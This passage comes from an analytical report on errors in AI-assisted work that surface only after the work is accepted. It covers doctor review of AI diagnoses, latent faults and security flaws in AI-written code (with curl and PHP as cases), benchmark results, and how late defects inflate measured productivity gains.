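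accuracy after review = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The doctor's review improves accuracy only if (1 − p)b is greater than pa, where p is the AI's accuracy, a is the chance that the doctor overrules a correct diagnosis, and b is the chance that the doctor fixes a wrong one. With an 83 percent accurate AI, b has to be about five times a, and the required ratio rises as the AI improves. The table is for a careful doctor who overrules only 5 percent of the correct diagnoses.

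| AI's accuracy | Share of its errors the doctor must fix to break even |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% |
| 83% | 24% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | More than all of them |

The generalists might fix 24 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would correctly diagnose 36 percent of the cases the AI gets wrong. The true figure is probably lower because hard cases tend to be hard for everybody. Doctors also have to know when to insist on their own diagnosis.

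How well a weaker checker does depends partly on what the AI shows them. The specialists in *DeepFact* did poorly by themselves, but much better once the AI showed them its evidence. A doctor who sees only the name of a disease has much less information for checking the AI's answer.

The table also counts all errors as equally serious. A doctor who slightly lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the few mistakes that would kill someone. The doctor may also know things the AI doesn't, for instance that a patient has stopped taking a medicine or is playing down the pain. Microsoft's simulation gave the doctor and the AI the same case, so it couldn't measure the value of that knowledge.

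A generalist who would never have thought of a rare infection can still order the blood test that confirms it, and for the patient that test may be a better second opinion than another doctor's. But no test can confirm that someone with a slipped disc should have surgery now instead of waiting to see if it heals. Even a patient who has the operation and recovers won't find out whether waiting would have worked as well.

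## Errors that surface after the work is accepted

Some mistakes come to light only after someone has accepted the work and started using it. Software offers the best evidence on these mistakes because programmers record every change to a project, including who made it, when, and which later change replaced it. Few organisations keep a comparable record for market briefs or legal advice.

### How a latent error arises

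*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug introduced by Devin, an AI agent that writes code with little supervision. Devin added a few lines to Firecrawl, a popular open-source tool, and one of them used a value called "cache" that the function never defined. The code was in Python, which looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the rest of the program could run normally while anyone who used that function got an error. The project's maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later.

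Checking that the program starts and runs would not have revealed this fault. Like most quick checks, this one tests a proxy, something that usually accompanies correctness and is easier to observe. Passing a set of tests is a better proxy, but it doesn't guarantee correctness either.

Many faults also appear only under unusual conditions. In December 2024 Devin wrote code that requests web search results from a remote service without setting a time limit. The program works until the service stops responding, and then it may wait forever. The line was still in the project when Liu and colleagues checked in 2026.

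Other faults do no harm until something else changes. Suppose an AI writes a billing function that assumes every customer pays the same sales tax rate. Every bill is correct until the company starts selling in a second state, perhaps two years later.

Meanwhile, other work comes to depend on the function. By the time someone notices the wrong tax, the totals have gone into refunds, accounts and tax returns. Correcting the records might take several weeks, even if correcting the function takes ten minutes. A programmer may also have seen that the totals looked wrong and adjusted them elsewhere, and fixing the function will then make the adjusted figures wrong.

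### Passing the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives AI models real problems that people reported in open-source projects. It counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests, so no expert has to review it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared this check with expert review, which takes more work. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

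That figure is already adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without saying who wrote each change, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore counted 68 percent as 100 percent when scoring the models. Without this adjustment, the models' merge rates were a third to a half of their test scores.

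Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, and a project that relied on the tests alone would have accepted them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Such code may give the right answers for years and only take longer to modify. The share of test-passing changes with real errors was therefore lower than half.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise after comments, and the maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic checks. The newest model dates from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

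An earlier study by METR gives a rough idea of how much work can remain after AI-written code passes its tests. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but one of the four didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that the four needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers took per task.

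Four results are a tiny sample, and METR calls its time estimates very rough. But a team that merges code based only on test results will count those 26 minutes as saved, and will have to spend them later if it finds the problems.

### Why recent work looks cleaner than it is

Suppose a batch of work contains some hidden faults, and each has the same chance of surfacing in any given month, however long it has been there. If the average detection lag is L, then by time t

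share of faults known = 1 − e^(−t/L)

Suppose the average lag is 18 months, a figure chosen only for illustration. After three months, the ratio of elapsed time to average lag (t/L) is one sixth, and people know about only 15 percent of the faults.

| Months since acceptance | Share of faults known |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 6 | 28% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 24 | 74% |
| 36 | 86% |

Suppose a company compares an AI tool it adopted two years ago with one it adopted three months ago, using one batch of work from the start of each tool's use. Each batch contains 100 faults, but the company will know of 74 in the older batch and only 15 in the newer one, so the newer tool will seem about five times as reliable. A fairer comparison would count only the faults found in each batch's first three months.

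Growing output also keeps the known share low, because new work arrives faster than old faults surface. If the amount of accepted work grows at a steady rate g, the known share of all faults accepted so far settles at 1/(1 + gL) and stays there while the growth continues. If output doubles every six months, g is about 0.116 a month and the known share is 32 percent.

Anyone who knew L could correct for this by dividing the number of known faults by the share that should have surfaced. But the result depends heavily on L. Twelve known faults after three months would imply a total of about 78 if L is 18 months, and about 31 if L is six months.

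Averaging the lags of the faults found so far underestimates L. Three months after acceptance, no known fault can have a lag longer than three months. If the true average is 18 months, the known faults will have an average lag of about 1.5 months.

Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, warns of a similar mistake in studies of how long code lasts. Gurov studied 32.5 million lines from 120 projects and found that an analysis of completed lifetimes alone would discard three quarters of the lines. Survival analysis, the standard remedy, includes the lines that are still there by recording that each lasted at least until the end of the data. This works less well for hidden faults, because a researcher can count the lines that remain in a project but needs an audit to estimate how many faults remain in them.

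Real faults probably don't surface at a constant rate. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed AI-written changes for 30 days after merging, and half of the fixes in that period came within the first week. If faults surfaced at a constant rate and took 18 months to surface on average, only about 24 percent of those fixes would have come that early.

This is probably because some faults affect the first people to use the code, while others appear only under rare conditions. Suppose 40 out of 100 faults take an average of half a month to surface, and the other 60 take an average of three years. About 36 faults will surface in the first month and only two in the third. By the end of the third month, the team might reasonably think the work was nearly clean, even though 55 faults remained.

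### What automatic analysis finds in AI-written code

Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 AI-written changes in 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a change as AI-written only if its record named one of five AI coding tools, for example in the author's email address or in a line crediting the tool as co-author. They reviewed 100 of these labels by hand and confirmed 99, but couldn't confirm the other because its project was no longer available. The method misses AI code that people added without saying so.

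Automatic code analysis was run on the files before and after each change. A new fault was attributed to the change only if it was on a line the change had altered. About 9 percent of the changes introduced at least one fault.

| Type of fault | Introduced | Compared with the number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells, which make code harder to maintain | 432,748 | 439,817 removed, a net fall of 7,069 |
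| Correctness faults, which can make a program fail | 28,931 | More introduced than removed |
| Security faults | 22,687 | About 1.5 introduced for each one removed |

The AI tools removed slightly more minor faults than they added, but the more serious types of fault increased. The net fall in minor faults is under 2 percent of the number introduced, but it still counts against the idea that AI simply fills projects with untidy code.

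All 28,931 correctness faults came from just 1,650 changes, or about one change in 180, and 23,856 of the faults were undefined names like the one in Firecrawl. A single missing definition can produce a fault on every line that uses the name, so the total overstates how widespread the problem was.

Liu and colleagues could trace 464,900 of the AI-introduced faults to the latest version of the code, and 22.7 percent of them, more than 100,000, were still there in February 2026. The share was about the same for faults less than three months old (21.3 percent) as for those more than nine months old (22.8 percent), which suggests that developers remove most of these faults fairly quickly and then leave the rest alone. Some of the faults disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file.

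Most of the surviving faults are probably not latent errors, because anyone who ran the same analysis software would have seen them on the first day. The software detects only patterns that it has rules for, such as an undefined name or a request without a time limit. It can't check whether a program does what it should, so it would miss the wrong tax rate in the billing function. It also flags some correct code. When two of the researchers inspected 99 flagged faults, about 14 percent were not real.

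Nearly half of the changes were less than three months old. If they also contain faults that the software can't detect, and those faults take an average of 18 months to surface, only about a fifth would have done so by the time of the study.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written changes with human-written ones, so their results can't show whether people would have introduced fewer faults. They explain that developers often use AI without recording it, which makes it hard to assemble a reliable sample of purely human code.

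The results are also a poor guide to choosing between tools. Claude's changes introduced 1.95 faults on average and Devin's 0.89, but the tools may have done different kinds of work. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 AI-written bug fixes and found that differences between tools largely disappeared once they adjusted for the size of the changes.

### How AI-written code compares with human-written code

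GitClear, a software analytics company, reported that as AI tools spread, developers were revising or reverting a growing share of new code within two weeks. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether AI-written code is this short-lived. They followed about 649,000 lines from AI and human contributions to the same 215 projects. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0 percent of the AI-written lines and 34.5 percent of the human-written ones, with every contribution given equal weight. The rates were about the same in the first two weeks.

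This is evidence against the worry about disposable code, but it is weaker evidence about faults. As Rahman and colleagues point out, code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. Developers also delete plenty of sound code. In Gurov's data, about a quarter of all lines were deleted when someone removed their file or made a large edit to it, usually because of a decision about a whole feature. The definition of deletion also matters a great deal, since Gurov found that half of all lines are gone within 3.0 years, or within 1.3 years if moving or editing a line counts as deleting it.

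*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects for about a year, up to May 2026. Developers changed AI-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall. But bug fixes, which measure errors more directly, had changed 4.0 percent of the AI-written lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7 percent of the human-written ones. After allowing for differences between projects and file types, Xia and Miller estimate that AI-written lines needed corrections at 1.49 times the rate of human-written lines, with a 95 percent interval from 1.05 to 2.12.

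Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method. They used an AI judge, which they had tested against human reviewers, to find later changes that fixed a problem in a particular earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7 percent of merged AI changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3 percent of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI changes, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

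In the full set of AI changes, 22.9 percent had a later fix that touched one of the same files, but only 4.5 percent had one that the judge or the reviewers confirmed. Without the confirmation step, AI code would have looked five times as faulty.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) casts doubt on the gap between how long AI and human code lasts. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalyzed their earlier data using 88 combinations of reasonable measurement choices. Depending on the choices, Devin's code seemed to last longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. One contribution held 41.7 percent of Devin's lines, so the result depended heavily on whether the analysis gave equal weight to each line or to each contribution.

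They also found that fixing defects accounted for about a quarter of the later changes to both AI-written and human-written code. When they applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, they got conflicting results. AI-written code needed corrections at 0.68 times the human rate when they sorted changes mainly by keywords, but at 1.37 times the human rate when language models read the descriptions instead. Neither result was clearly different from equal rates. Keywords are a crude guide because programmers often write "fix" when they are only tidying the layout of code.

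Some early changes that look like fixes may also be continuations of unfinished work. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin changed its own earlier code. In 14 of them, the change continued the original task or a series of tasks that included it. Counting such changes as repairs would make Devin's first version look more faulty than it was, although the person who accepted it may have thought the job was done.

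AI-written code from 2025 and early 2026 probably needed more early bug fixes than human code, perhaps 50% more. The difference could still be much smaller, or zero. Many of the agents in these studies are now old, and some of the code labeled human was probably written with unrecorded AI help, which would hide part of any difference.

Careful review before merging may reduce the problem. Xia and Miller found that projects that merged more changes without review also changed their AI-written code more often, relative to human code. This relative rate was about 6 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes merged without review. The rate includes changes of every kind, including new features, and projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways.

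Late errors also take people less work if an AI can repair them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the faulty code also submitted 69.6 percent of the confirmed fixes. But in Xia and Miller's data, which cover a longer period, people made more than half of the bug fixes to AI-written lines. Even when an agent writes the fix, a person may have had to notice the fault and request the repair.

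None of these comparisons can detect faults that take years to surface. If the average lag were 18 months, about 5 percent of the faults would surface within 30 days and about half within a year. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that few researchers have rechecked a claim after enough time has passed.

Short studies can still compare AI code with human code fairly if faults in both surface equally fast. If AI mistakes are subtler and take longer to find, the early figures make AI code look better than it is. The figures make it look worse than it is if developers watch AI code more closely and find its faults sooner.

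## Security flaws

Most software faults eventually break something, and a user who notices may report it. A security flaw can remain for years in a program that works well for all its users, and the first person to find it may be an attacker, who won't report it.

An ordinary test confirms that a program does what it should with a particular input. Security also requires that no input makes the program do what it should not. Programmers can't test every input, but most users send typical ones, so a few typical tests catch many of the faults those users would encounter. Attackers, however, look for unusual inputs that nobody tested.

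### A page that passes every test

A clinic might ask an AI system to build a web page where patients can see their test results. A patient logs in and enters a record number, and the server sends back the record. The clinic confirms that a patient sees the right result, that a wrong password doesn't work, and that a nonexistent record number produces an error. But the server never checks that the record belongs to the patient who asked for it, so any patient can read another's results by entering a different number.

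If the clinic has 1,000 patients with ten records each, there are 10 million combinations of patient and record. The page should show the record in 10,000 of them and withhold it in the other 9.99 million. All the clinic's successful look-ups came from those 10,000.

A single test from the larger group would have exposed the flaw. It takes a minute to log in as one patient and ask for another's record, but somebody has to think of doing it. A reviewer who reads the code has to notice a line that isn't there, and then has to work out whether it is really missing:

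- where the record number comes from, and whether a user can change it
- who may see which records, including parents, carers and doctors
- whether another part of the program checks permission before the request arrives
- which other routes lead to the same records, such as search, downloads and email reminders

The rule about who may see which information isn't in the code, and the clinic may never have written it down. If parents may see a child's results only until the child turns 16, a page that checks whether the viewer is a family member could still be wrong.

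### Scoring the same code twice

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often AI-written code works but isn't secure. They started from 150 real flaws, mostly in public projects. For each flaw, they removed the code around it, from a single function to thousands of lines, and had AI agents rewrite it from a specification that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded. Each of six models did 450 tasks, and four of them repeated all the tasks with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

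| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

Kimi K3 narrowly had the best score for working code and the worst for secure code, so a customer who checked only that the programs ran would have had no warning of the security flaws.

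Seven of the 150 flaws were like the clinic's, letting a user access someone else's data by supplying a different identifier. The published percentages imply that the six models made 126 attempts at these tasks and produced 124 working programs, 25 of which were secure.

The models did best with protections that careful programmers include anyway, such as checking that a program doesn't read past the end of a block of memory. They produced working, secure code in 34 percent of attempts at tasks about memory errors. They did worst when the protection depended on a rule missing from the specification. On tasks about flaws that reveal information to the wrong people, they succeeded in one of 144 attempts.

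Reminding models to write secure code is well worth doing. It raised three models' scores by at least 15 points and barely affected whether the code worked. But the models still failed most tasks, and the scores for revealing information stayed near the bottom. A request for secure code doesn't specify, for example, which patients a carer may look up.

These results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues chose places where a flaw had already occurred and favoured ones with large, complicated fixes. The benchmark also can't show whether people or AI write safer code, since the original code, much of it presumably by people, would by design score zero on every task. Some models also reproduced the flawed original from memory. On the other hand, the security tests checked only for the flaw already known, so code that passed may have contained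 others.

Good security tests also take a lot of work to write. Five security experts found that many existing tests checked the text of the code instead of its behaviour, so a program could sometimes pass just by including the right comment. They rewrote the tests with an AI agent's help and confirmed that each failed on the flawed code and passed on the repaired code. A company that has just received a new program can't write tests this way because it doesn't yet know of any flaws to test for.

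*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes two other benchmarks that score the same code for function and security. DualGauge runs the code and has a language model judge each test result, while BaxBench carries out attacks on the finished application.

### How long flaws stay hidden

Some of the best records of how long security flaws last come from curl, a free data transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, traces every confirmed vulnerability back to the change that introduced it. Stenberg's *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (December 2024) reported a median of 2,583 days, or just over seven years, between introduction and repair across 161 vulnerabilities. His *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that the median had fallen to about six years, with an average of about eight.

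Estimates for other software are mostly shorter, though researchers measure lifetimes in different ways. *What Happens When We Fuzz* (2023) cites a 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which security bugs in the median project lasted 438 days. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) found averages between 847 and 1,473 days, depending on the collection of packages. For 549 Android flaws, *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us* (2019) put the minimum lifetime generally between 300 and 800 days. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives 218 weeks, but acknowledges that this is probably too long because it counts every version that might have contained the flaw.

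Curl's flaws have such long lifetimes partly because the project is almost thirty years old, and a young project can't have old flaws. All the figures also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. If flaws in AI-written code surfaced at a constant rate and took eight years on average to find, as they do in curl, people would find only about 12 percent of them in the first year. Stenberg similarly says that it will take many years to see how a change made to curl today affects the number of vulnerabilities.

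### Tracing published flaws to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks published vulnerabilities that researchers can trace to AI-written code. It lists 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, of which 43 were critical or high in severity.

The method described in Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* is similar to Stenberg's, but mostly automatic. Software starts from the repair and searches the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. It then looks for labels left by 40 AI coding tools, the same kind of evidence Liu and colleagues used. Finally, a language model checks whether that change caused the flaw or only touched the same file.

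The researchers scanned 46,831 security notices, but only 24 percent included a fix they could trace. They also can't detect unlabeled AI code. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the true number was probably 5 to 10 times higher, or 390 to 780. Zhao based this on projects like OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 security notices, but only about 20 cases with clear traces of AI. This is weak evidence for the multiplier, since other projects may label their AI code more consistently.

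Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The increase could come from more AI-written code, more people searching for flaws, or older AI code reaching the age at which its flaws surface. Like Charlotin's list of court decisions, these counts don't include an error rate, so they can't show whether AI code is less secure than human code.

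### Cheaper searches for old flaws

AI has also made it much easier to look for flaws, whoever wrote the code. Stenberg writes that AI tools prompted two to three hundred bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months up to May 2026, and that probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. The project had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history up to that month. Its next three releases fixed another 49, about a fifth of the new total. One of the 49 had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

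Finding these flaws makes curl safer, but a search that finds few is weak evidence that few remain. In May someone used Anthropic's model Mythos to scan 178,000 lines of curl's code. The scan reported five vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one. That result set off a wider search, and the June release fixed 18. Since flaws in curl are usually years old, most of the others were probably in the code Mythos had scanned. In September an Anthropic researcher using a newer scanner reported a memory error that Stenberg ranks among curl's worst in a long time, although it is very hard to exploit in practice.

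Consider a program that has an even chance of containing one serious flaw, and a scanner that would find the flaw half the time. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, because

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

Running the same scanner again may lower the chance very little, since it could miss the same flaw for the same reason.

Attackers can run these searches too, and they need only one usable flaw. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) expects getting everyone to install the fixes to take even longer than writing them, and thinks this is probably a good time for attackers.

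### The rush to patch

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that more than 70 percent of websites use by some estimates, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the problem before attackers did. But a security audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP team took no action at first, then struggled to agree on a fix, partly because any change might break other software and partly because nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server.

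After reports from AI-assisted audits showed the danger in August 2026, the security team made the repair its top priority. Several groups of researchers found the same two flaws, which suggests that the flaws were real, but also that attackers with similar tools could have found them.

The repairs came ten weeks after the first August report. In the last few days of that wait, some of the details leaked through rumours and a researcher's video, and one company released the repaired software early, which gave attackers a chance to study it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the repair. The discovery may have left the owners of those systems worse off, at least if attackers would otherwise have taken years to find the flaws.

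Repairs can also cause failures, and there is less time to test them when attackers may soon exploit the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of outages in November. One took down an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after they were patched following the PHP alert.

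That explanation comes from one official and covers one outage, and the agency itself mentioned only scheduled maintenance. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft's outage on 11 November is a clearer example of a latent error. The company blamed a failure during a server upgrade and traced it to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It said AI was not the cause.

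### Reports that maintainers have to check

A stranger can produce a vulnerability report with a few AI prompts, but software maintainers have to investigate it before they can safely dismiss it. As a result, maintainers can receive more AI-written reports than they have time to check.

For years curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received a large number of false AI-written reports, and in January 2026 it received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg had already tried using a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project shut down the bounty on 1 February.

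The false reports had practically disappeared by spring, but the curl team's workload grew. Reports arrived at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and about 15 or 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI. If each report took three hours to assess (an illustrative figure), the team would spend about 20 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed, not counting the time to fix it.

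*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) breaks down 45 findings from an AI scanner in detail. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs that were still useful to report, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining finding had the problem backwards. If a maintainer had trusted the scanner because of its other 44 findings and followed its advice on this one, they would have created the vulnerability it described.

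A report is much easier to check when it includes a reproducer, a small program that triggers the reported problem. AI now often supplies one. Without it, the maintainers have to build their own. A reproducer shows that the behaviour is real, but not that it is a vulnerability. Three of the five problems that Mythos called "confirmed" were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the team spent hours sorting through the five. Other reports involve combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use.

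In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its members could recover. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users get the fix, but he sees no way to avoid it.

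## How late errors inflate measured productivity gains

Someone who uses AI to write a vulnerability report in five minutes may save an afternoon. A survey of AI users would count that afternoon as a gain but leave out the hours that curl's maintainers then spend on the report. Such extra work is easy to miss because other people do it or because it comes after the measuring has stopped.

Researchers can overstate a productivity gain if they stop timing when a worker hands over a draft, count output such as lines of code without checking how much of it was accepted, or leave out the time colleagues spend fixing the result. Even if they avoid these mistakes, they may end the study before people find most of the errors.

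### The stopwatch and the ledger

Lijo took the title *Counting the Bandages* from a story about Frank Gilbreth, an early efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. The method saved him 44 seconds, but one morning he spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Gilbreth saved 44 seconds on what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, which times only the shave, but lost 76 seconds on the ledger view, which also includes the bandaging.

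The ledger tracks a piece of work until somebody uses it, and records both the minutes saved and the errors that got through. Of the two analysts with the ninety-minute brief, the careful one saved 56 minutes by the stopwatch and the quick one saved 84. The ledger treats the quick analyst's extra 28 minutes as provisional, because two wrong figures got through. Fixing them might take an apology and a corrected page, or much more if the client has already used the figures to price an offer.

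A ledger needs the minutes saved per task and the extra escaped defects per task. The second number is the share of AI-assisted work that contains a defect minus the share of unaided work that does, since people also make mistakes without AI. Dividing one by the other gives the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped defects per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. It breaks even if each extra defect takes 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with, so it is worth using if they take less than ten hours each. A manager who knows roughly how long defects take to deal with can decide without anyone else's opinion of how bad an error is.

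Lijo estimates that GPT-4 broke even on the brand problem in the Boston Consulting Group experiment if an error took about 48 minutes to fix, only ten minutes more than unaided consultants spent on the whole task. GPT-4 was therefore worth using only if the company could notice and reverse a bad investment within that time. The AI reviewer that Lijo misled about the error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the wrong figures it let through added 135 minutes of work per draft, assuming the 600 minutes per error set in its prompt.

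### Adding the delay

Suppose each escaped defect in the first example costs 1,000 minutes, well above the break-even cost. The true result per task is a loss:

18 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −12 minutes

Researchers can count only the defects that have surfaced. With the illustrative 18-month average lag used earlier, about 15 percent will have surfaced after three months. Researchers who measure at that point will find under 5 minutes per task lost to defects and report a gain of about 13 minutes.

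| Months of follow-up | Share of extra defects found | Apparent result per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 minutes gained |
| 3 | 15% | 13 minutes gained |
| 6 | 28% | 9 minutes gained |
| 12 | 49% | 3 minutes gained |
| 24 | 74% | 4 minutes lost |
| 36 | 86% | 8 minutes lost |
| No limit | 100% | 12 minutes lost |

The apparent gain doesn't reach zero until about 16 and a half months. Calculating the break-even time per defect from the early data doesn't help, because the same defects are missing. After three months, the calculation gives about 3,900 minutes instead of 600, so a manager who knows that each defect takes up 1,000 minutes would still approve the tool.

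Each defect may also cost more the later it is found, as with the billing function whose wrong tax rate spread into refunds and tax returns.

Michels and colleagues found that most of the early claims that were later rechecked did not hold up. Their clearest case comes from customer service. In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that AI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fifteen months later, it admitted that quality had fallen and began rehiring.

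### Counting output

Software companies often report how much code their engineers produce with AI. According to Michels and colleagues, an internal study that Anthropic published in December 2025 found that its engineers were merging 67 percent more pull requests per day. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it. The engineers also estimated that they were 50 percent more productive.

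Merged changes are better evidence than lines written, because somebody accepted them. But if the average change had shrunk by 40 percent, a 67 percent increase in their number would represent no extra work. The count also leaves out how long reviewers spent and how many changes later needed repair. Michels and colleagues therefore class it as a measure of volume. The true productivity gain could be much smaller than 67 percent, or larger if the engineers were also taking on harder problems.

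Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has data on some of the extra work that measured productivity gains leave out. Michels and colleagues report its results for 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Developers finished 33.7 percent more tasks, while bugs per developer rose by 54 percent and code review time rose by 441 percent. If the task count is also per developer, bugs per finished task rose by only about 15 percent. Review time rose much more, but the number of hours this added depends on how much time the teams spent on review before.

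Workers can't reliably estimate from memory the time that measurements leave out. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, some with AI and some without. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer. That figure describes the typical task; Lijo reanalysed the data and found that total hours rose by 24 percent. Developers also spent 14.9 minutes fixing an AI-assisted change after review, compared with 9.7 for an unaided one, though this difference could be due to chance.

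The tools have improved since then. Lijo reports that in METR's follow-up, the developers who returned took 18 percent less time with AI by one averaging method and 25 percent less by another. Michels and colleagues describe the same 18 percent as a continuing slowdown, apparently because they misread the minus sign. Only nine developers returned, and METR warns that they may not be typical. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence of a speedup, but it is still a good reason not to quote the 2025 slowdown as a fact about current tools.

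### Time that colleagues spend

*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) defines "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. In its survey of 1,150 US desk workers, 40 percent said they had received some in the past month. Respondents estimated that each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. Of those who used AI at work, 18 percent admitted sending workslop themselves, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*.

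These are respondents' own estimates, based on their own judgment of what counted. Stanford researchers ran the survey with BetterUp, a coaching company that sells a service for the problem it describes. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures conflict because $186 a month for every employee would come to $22 million a year. The $9 million is about right if only the 40 percent who received workslop bear the cost, which makes the average about $74 a month per employee.

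A bigger problem is that the survey covers only the bad cases. Suppose AI saves the sender an hour on every memo, and one memo in ten wastes 116 minutes of its recipient's time. Over ten memos, senders save 600 minutes and recipients lose 116, so the company still gains about eight hours. Axios also points out that employees wrote poor memos long before AI, and the survey didn't measure how much time those took.

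Two later surveys suggest the problem is real. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use AI agents, asked 299 people about material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Fifty-five percent had handled some, spending a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. The engineers' estimates of the time their own tools saved did not account for those hours, so adding up the estimates would overstate the company's gain.

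In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9 percent, described AI moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who send AI-generated documents with a request to verify them, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". Another expected to be wary of anything else from a sender who had done this. That caution adds checking time to the sender's later work, even when that work is fine.

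Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for the same shift in records of what people did. GitHub released a preview of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021 and endorsed it for only some programming languages. Xu and colleagues compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in other languages, before and after the release.

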